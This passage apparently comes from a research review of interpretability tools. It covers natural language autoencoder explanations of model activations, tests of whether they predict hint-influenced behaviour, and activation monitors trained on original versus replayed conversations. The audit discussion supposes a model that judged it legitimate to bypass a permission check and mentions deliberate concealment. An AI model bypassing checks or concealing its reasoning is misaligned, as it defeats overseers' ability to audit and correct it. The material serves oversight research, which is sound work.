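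The main difficulty seems to be that explanations mention the cause and the behaviour without connecting them. A judge examined NLA explanations for 479 true claims and found the causal link stated explicitly for only three. Weaker clues were more common, but they added almost nothing to what the predictor could already infer from the transcript.

CHIVE keeps the model fixed and varies the text, so it isn't a fixed-input comparison. It is relevant because an explanation that captured how this particular model was processing the prompt should help predict what the model would do after the prompt was edited. The result also shows why success with model organisms may not carry over to ordinary behaviour. A Taboo organism's secret is absent from the prompt, so it stands out in an explanation. In the xqc case, the transcript already contained both the cause and the behaviour, and only the connection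 between them was missing. A verbalizer could distinguish the moon organism from the ship organism every time without helping to explain why a model copied the wrong default.

A second experiment tested more directly whether it matters which model acted. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict the effects of edits on their own behaviour and on each other's. For each target, both predictors received the same number of training examples, about 24,000. If a model can use information about its own internal state, it should predict its own behaviour better than the other model can, but neither model did. Earlier experiments in narrower settings gave mixed results. The researchers suggest that an advantage might appear only with more training.

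They also checked whether the causes NLAs had suggested would otherwise have been hard to find. They described four behaviours from the original NLA research to older Claude models, without providing any explanations of activations. For the language switching, Opus 4.1 included faulty training data among its first three guesses in all ten attempts, and Opus 4.5 did so in six of ten. The explanations may still have helped researchers choose between hypotheses, but the older models could suggest this one without them.

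In a blog post with the same title, Karvonen and colleagues discuss what this means for pre-release audits. Suppose an explanation suggests that a model thought it was legitimate to bypass a permission check. This is reassuring only if the model would have respected the check had it thought otherwise, which is a causal claim. They recommend treating such claims only as suggestive, and point out that most case studies in system cards don't report what a reader could have concluded from the transcript alone. They add that the behaviours in their test are simpler than many that auditors investigate, so the tools might do better on behaviours such as deliberate concealment.

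### Explanations that beat the model's own reading

Whether explanations add anything also depends on who reads the transcript. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* tested how well Qwen3-8B could identify the age group of blog authors, when a book was written, and the native language of people writing essays in English. For nearly all of 32 ways of asking, Qwen was more accurate when it read NLA explanations of its own activations than when it read the text. The activations evidently held information that Qwen couldn't easily report. But Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen from the text alone, so an auditor with access to a stronger model may gain little from explanations of a weaker model's activations. Auditing a frontier model is the more serious problem, because there is no stronger model to read the transcript.

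The same paper's hint-influence test concerns the target model's behaviour instead of its text. A judge uses an NLA explanation to decide whether a misleading black square caused Qwen's wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. In an earlier version by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the explanation only had to reveal whether the squares marked correct answers, which anyone could determine by reading the questions.

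Qwen answers correctly once the misleading square is removed in 438 cases, and gives the same wrong answer with or without it in another 438. The researchers matched the two groups for difficulty. Both groups contain a misleading square and a wrong answer, so a verbalizer that recovers those facts alone can't distinguish them.

Scores on this test levelled off early in training, perhaps because activations hold little information of this kind. The position of the activation may also be partly responsible. The NLA explains the activation at the last square, before Qwen answers. If that square marks the first option, Qwen hasn't yet processed the others, so the activation can't show how Qwen compares them. Explaining activations just before the answer would be a fairer test of whether the information exists.

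One could turn this into a fixed-input comparison by fine-tuning a copy of Qwen to ignore the squares and giving both models the same questions. A good explanation would show that the square misled the original but not the copy. The comparison would be most informative on questions where only the original chooses the marked option.

### Replaying the text without the original computation

A model's activations change when it processes the same conversation again in a slightly different form, even if the words stay the same. Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) used this in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* to measure how much the original activations matter. They trained monitors, which are yes-or-no classifiers, to predict whether a model would have changed its answer without a hint. The conversations were forum posts in which people asked whether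 they had behaved badly, with the user adding an opinion to sway the model.

Each monitor was a low-rank adapter that became active only after the conversation had ended. It could use the model's stored computations but couldn't alter them. The researchers trained separate monitors on four versions of each conversation:

- The original version reproduced the exact conversation in which the model had acted.
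- The paraphrased version reworded the user's message.
- The serialized version kept every word but put the whole conversation into a single user message.
- The system-prompted version kept the words and format but added an instruction saying that the conversation was a replay.

Every monitor had to predict what happened in the original run. The table gives the average AUROC over five training runs, with two other methods for comparison. In self-report, the model answers the question without any training. The answer-margin method uses only how strongly the model preferred its answer over the alternative in the original run.

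| Method | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B | Gemma 4 12B | Gemma 4 31B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-report | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Answer margin | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Monitor, paraphrased | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Monitor, serialized | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Monitor, system-prompted | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Monitor, original | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

The original computation helped for every model, but by at most 0.014 over the best replay. In a separate check, monitors could detect whether the researchers had added or subtracted a random vector, which the text didn't reveal. The small advantage therefore isn't due to the monitors being unable to read activations.

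The advantage was often larger on cases where paraphrasing changed the correct label. In these cases, the model's answer without the hint depended on the wording of the post, so its general content was a poor guide to the model's behaviour. One would expect the original activations to be most useful here. The answer margin, however, became much less reliable.

Oldfield and colleagues studied trained classifiers, so their results don't show whether a written explanation would contain the same information. The replays also go through the same model that acted, so a monitor trained on a replay can still use tendencies in that model's weights, such as how readily it gives in to users. The small advantage of the original run therefore doesn't mean that a reader with only the text would do as well.

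To test how much a monitor's predictions depend on access to the model that acted, one could replay the same conversations through a fine-tuned copy that reacts differently to hints, and train a monitor on the copy's activations to predict what the original did. If this monitor did as well as one trained on the original's activations, the predictions wouldn't depend on access to the original. If it did much worse, especially on conversations where the two models react differently, the original's activations would contain information about its behaviour that the text and the copy's activations don't provide.
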